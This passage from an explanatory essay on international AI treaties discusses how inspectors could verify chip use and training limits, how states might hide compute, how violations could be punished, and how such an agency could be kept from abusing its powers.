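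Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none were removed. These steps would not show whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than when they answer users' questions, so slow cables would prevent training but still let the chips answer questions. Inspectors could also measure power use, or repeat some of the declared work to see whether they got the same results. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

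### A fixed limit when costs fall

The table shows how much the agreement's limits of 10<sup>24</sup> operations for a training run and 16 undeclared chips would weaken as algorithms improve, if the computation needed for the same result keeps falling by two-thirds a year. That rate comes from research published in 2024. The table starts from August 2025 because Scher and colleagues chose the limits for the algorithms of that time.

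| Date | Operations needed to match a 10<sup>24</sup> run of August 2025 | H100s needed to match 16 in August 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| August 2025 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 16 |
| December 2026 | 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.7 |
| August 2028 | 3.7 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 0.6 |
| August 2030 | 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 0.07 |

By December 2026, a developer who stayed just within the limit could train a model that would have taken 4.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in August 2025, more than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below such models to leave a margin, but 16 months of ordinary progress would erase that margin. By late 2029, training such a model would take fewer than 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the threshold below which developers do not have to report it.

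The agency could keep lowering its limits, but by early 2028 the 16-chip rule would have become a one-chip rule, and soon afterwards it would cover home computers. Scher and colleagues do not want anyone to monitor those, so they would stop research that reduces the computation needed for training. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The transformer, a design that eight researchers published in 2017 and most language models now use, alone cut that computation to about a seventh. A limit on training also misses some of what developers gain afterwards by letting a finished model work longer on each question.

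### What is hard to see

The research ban would cover better training methods for general AI, better AI chips, and ways to train one model across many scattered sites. Some of the knowledge about scattered training is already public. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described a Google DeepMind method that needed about a hundredth of the usual data traffic between data centres. If many small sites can do the work of one large one, satellite images and electricity bills will reveal much less.

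American and Chinese officials would check for forbidden research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in selected organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could probably track those people, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

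Models cannot be recalled once people have copied them. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and had released many of them for anyone to download. The agreement would let people keep using these models but would ban further training on them above 10<sup>23</sup> operations. A group with 16 chips, few enough that it would not have to declare them, would take about ten weeks to reach that limit.

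Checking what an existing model is doing is also harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. A company could use a permitted model to do forbidden AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Given the pace of progress that the UN's scientific panel has since reported, that assumption was not going to hold for long.

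*Verification for International AI Governance* also identifies the difficulty of proving a negative. Inspectors can disprove a government's claim to have no hidden data centres by finding one, but no number of clean inspections can prove the claim true. Some subjects may also be out of reach for political reasons. The paper expects severe obstacles to detailed rules on mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

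### How much cheating Plan A allows for

The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, in which the United States and China slow down together, assumes that some chips will stay hidden. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and auditors would watch the factories. Officials would trace existing chips through the makers' customer records and move them to licensed data centres, where the other country's auditors could check the monitoring equipment. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

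A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China, if it began diverting computing power a year before the deal, might hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. That many actual H100s would draw more than a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If the work divided perfectly among them, they could finish a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about eleven minutes. Plan A can tolerate a secret project of this size, but it would be a disaster under the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted.

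Plan A accepts the risk because the project calculates that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, by which time the open developers should have made AI safe. This estimate is fragile, because the team had different intuitions about secret projects and remains very uncertain. *Additional research for Plan A* says that such projects would be much more dangerous if the deal began after AI had started to automate its own development. It also concedes that a version of the plan that restricted computing power instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce.

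### Openness to inspectors and the protection of secrets

An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating can usually also see trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military plans. Scher and colleagues therefore propose fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. Armed forces might accept a treaty on those terms, but a government with a secret AI project would hide it at one of those sites.

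Plan A would avoid part of the problem by making companies publish their research. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member of the AI testing organisation METR, supports the idea, partly because openness would make it harder for a company to build secret loyalties into models that armies depend on. But the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The essay predicts a more limited system that relies on outside auditors.

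Engineers are trying to let inspectors check a data centre without reading its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes fitting a network tap, a device that copies passing data, to every cable between the computers and the outside world. The tap turns the data into a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The operator keeps the data and hands over only the hashes.

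Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the matching data. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a secure facility whose computers would examine the data and release only an answer in an agreed form. The inspectors have to trust the facility to be accurate, and the operator has to trust it not to leak. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes keeping the facility's computers off any outside network.

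Random checks are good at catching large-scale cheating. If one record in a hundred concealed forbidden work, 300 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the share were one in a million, the same chance would require about three million checks. The method works only for chips that the inspectors know about.

Taps on the cables inside a data centre would give a fuller picture, though they would have to sample the traffic because there is so much of it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts their cost at 0.2 to 1.5 per cent of the data centre's, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion centre. Leaving the chips idle would cost much more.

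For now, leaving chips idle may be the only option. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring equipment is one to two years away. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) and concluded in December that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down. Inspectors and satellites would then check that they stayed off. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from the hardware company Amodo, describes some early trials. Amodo is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the failures too.

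### Penalties

Baruch wanted penalties that no state could veto, but he never specified them, and his plan gave the Atomic Development Authority no army to impose them. In June 2023, Guerreschi proposed that states or companies that developed dangerous AI should face "severe embargos, or even surgical joint military action", like past attacks on the nuclear facilities of rogue states. He also wanted withdrawal from the organisation to carry severe consequences. He did not explain who would order an attack or how much evidence it would require. The evidence matters because a data centre that trains a forbidden model may look like any other.

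The 2025 agreement has more enforcement steps. The Executive Council could impose extra monitoring on a member that broke the rules, make it give up hardware, or call for sanctions. MIRI proposes that members refuse to sell AI chips or the machines that make them to countries outside the agreement, and ban imports of those countries' AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers, and poorer members would get technical help. Members would use cyberattacks, seizures of chips and military strikes only as a last resort.

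Trade restrictions are a fairly good way to enforce limits on AI without military force. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that cannot replace them slowly loses the ability to train large models. Restrictions would work far less well against China, which makes some of its own AI chips. They are also slow, and heavy sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons.

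Scher and colleagues try to speed up the earlier stages. An accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. It would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision to send them. Inspectors could arrive within a week unless the United States or China vetoed the visit.

However, any member with credible evidence could take "protective actions", including military ones, without asking the council first, so no other member could veto them. It would have to publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping, and could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The council would review the action afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto so that nations could punish a violator together. Scher and colleagues keep the veto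 and let countries act separately, which makes punishment more likely but lets the accusing country decide whether there was a violation.

### Acting against a nuclear-armed state

The countries targeted in earlier attacks of this kind had no nuclear weapons. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Stuxnet, reportedly an American and Israeli cyberweapon, destroyed Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The United States and China, home to most of the best-known AI developers, do have nuclear weapons, so joint strikes would be hardest to use against the countries most able to break the rules.

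Under the 2025 agreement, members would promise not to treat a justified protective action as a provocation or retaliate against it. A nuclear-armed government that had just lost its largest data centres might not feel bound by that promise. A vote by an international agency would make an attack look more legitimate, but would not reduce the attacker's risk of retaliation.

The evidence would also be less clear than in a nuclear crisis. A critic of the AI Futures Project's Plan A points out that both sides can use radar to check whether missiles are in the air. Experts may disagree about whether an AI project has become dangerous. The same critic objects that the plan gives the two powers the means to cripple each other's economies but no procedure for settling a dispute before they use them. In the scenario, the two presidents bargain, threaten and shout. The AI Futures Project replied that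 it would welcome a better procedure, and that even a loose deal would be better than none. That may be so, but a government would want to know the procedure before it gave a rival the power to cripple its economy.

Chips that stop working without regular approval from other governments come closest to the certain penalty Baruch wanted, because those governments only have to withhold approval to punish a violation. Scher and colleagues mention this option, which is also part of Plan A, and cite an estimate that secure controls built into chips would take two to five years to develop. Even then, each government would have to accept that its main rival could shut off its chips.

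Without such switches, only China and the United States could put serious pressure on each other. An agency could usefully give them reliable evidence and a place to argue, but it could not compel either of them.

### The fear of a world dictatorship

Smaller countries and private citizens would have more to fear from the agency. Guerreschi's 2023 version would have put leading AI researchers and every large data centre under the kind of surveillance that intelligence services use against weapons of mass destruction. He promised that researchers would be closely scrutinised, like nuclear scientists, but not treated as criminals. The 2025 agreement would require states to punish forbidden research and bar them from helping it by teaching or publishing. A ruler could try to silence an opponent by calling their work dangerous.

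Plan A raises a similar fear for ordinary users. The AI Futures Project's critic notes that the plan's monitoring would give governments physical access to the readable text that passes through AI systems. The plan would fully protect users' conversations only on the equivalent of 100,000 H100s worldwide, partially protect them on up to 100 million, and leave them unprotected on the rest, which could reach 100 billion. If people came to rely on AI for business, politics and private advice, the monitors could read most of their important conversations. The project answered that surveillance would be even worse under the other plans it had considered, except a complete halt to AI progress.

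Scher and colleagues concede that their own agreement "does include elements that could be misused for authoritarian abuse", and list the concentration of chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They judge the present course worse because a private company might build a superintelligence that obeyed it, which would give between one and ten people unrivalled power with little public oversight. They argue that narrow legal powers, publicity and control by several governments would reduce the danger from the agreement.

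The comparison is reasonable against an unrestrained race, but weaker against milder alternatives such as national licensing. It also understates how long the new powers would last, since the halt might continue for decades and the agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence is more likely to kill everyone than to obey its owners, so extinction is their main reason for accepting the risk of tyranny. Readers who think extinction is very unlikely have much less reason to accept that risk.

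### Whether the safeguards would work

The three-agency proposal relies on several protections, including the separation of the agencies. Separation would protect members against an ambitious director, and separate staffs might notice each other's mistakes. But it would do little to restrain a majority of member states if one governing body appointed all three directors and set their budgets. A majority that wanted to punish a country for criticising it could have the AI Safety Agency declare the leading company's model dangerous, the IT Security Agency withdraw the company's certificates, and the Lab cut off the country's access. None of the directors could easily refuse.

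James Madison argued in 1788 that each branch of a government should have as little part as possible in choosing the members of the others. An AI organisation could apply this principle by having different groups of states choose the heads of different agencies. It would also need judges whom the governing body could not dismiss.

International bodies have been hard to hold to account in court. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people, but American courts dismissed the victims' case because the UN has legal immunity. Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, had more success after a Security Council committee listed him in 2001 as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda and governments froze his assets without a hearing. The European Union's highest court struck down the EU's freeze in 2008. The UN then created an ombudsperson to review such cases and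 took Kadi off the list in 2012. A court outside the organisation helped him, and a charter that gave the agency complete immunity would remove that remedy.

Subsidiarity is a weak restraint if the organisation judges for itself what states can handle, because it will tend to find that they need help. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law breaches the principle. If a third of them do, the European Commission has to reconsider, but it can still go ahead. Parliaments reached that threshold three times between 2012 and 2016, and the Commission withdrew one of the proposals. States would have a stronger defence if the AI charter listed the organisation's powers, left everything else to them, and let an outside court settle disagreements.

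Citizen delegates would be independent of governments. They would make up a quarter of the founding assembly, so they could block a decision only if it required the agreement of more than three-quarters of the delegates. Their work would also end once they had drafted the charter. Guerreschi has called for citizens' assemblies in the organisation's later governance, but has not said what powers they would have. A right to suspend a new surveillance measure for six months, for example, would give them more power than a right to comment.

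A new convention every ten years or so could repair a bad charter if it actually met. The UN Charter provided for a vote in 1955 on whether to hold a review conference. Members agreed to hold one at an appropriate time but never have. The AI charter would need to set the convention's date and let states convene it without the organisation's consent. It could also make the most intrusive powers lapse unless the convention renewed them, which would give the organisation a reason not to delay it.

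The right to leave would be the simplest restraint on an abusive organisation, but it conflicts with enforcement. Under the 2025 agreement, a departing state would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large groups of chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. That would stop a cheating state from leaving with everything it needed, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also make leaving harder for a state that had good reason to go. A court might release such a state from the penalties if it proved that the organisation had broken its own charter.

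An agency that depends on its members for money, police and soldiers cannot do much against their combined will. The International Atomic Energy Agency has always worked under that restraint. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative has suggested giving Guerreschi's organisation exclusive control of one or a few of the world's most capable AI systems, which might free it from that restraint. It might use them to earn its own income, break into its members' computers and sway their voters. States that wanted to keep the power to refuse would do better to give their inspectors authority over chips and leave the most capable AI out of the inspectors' organisation.
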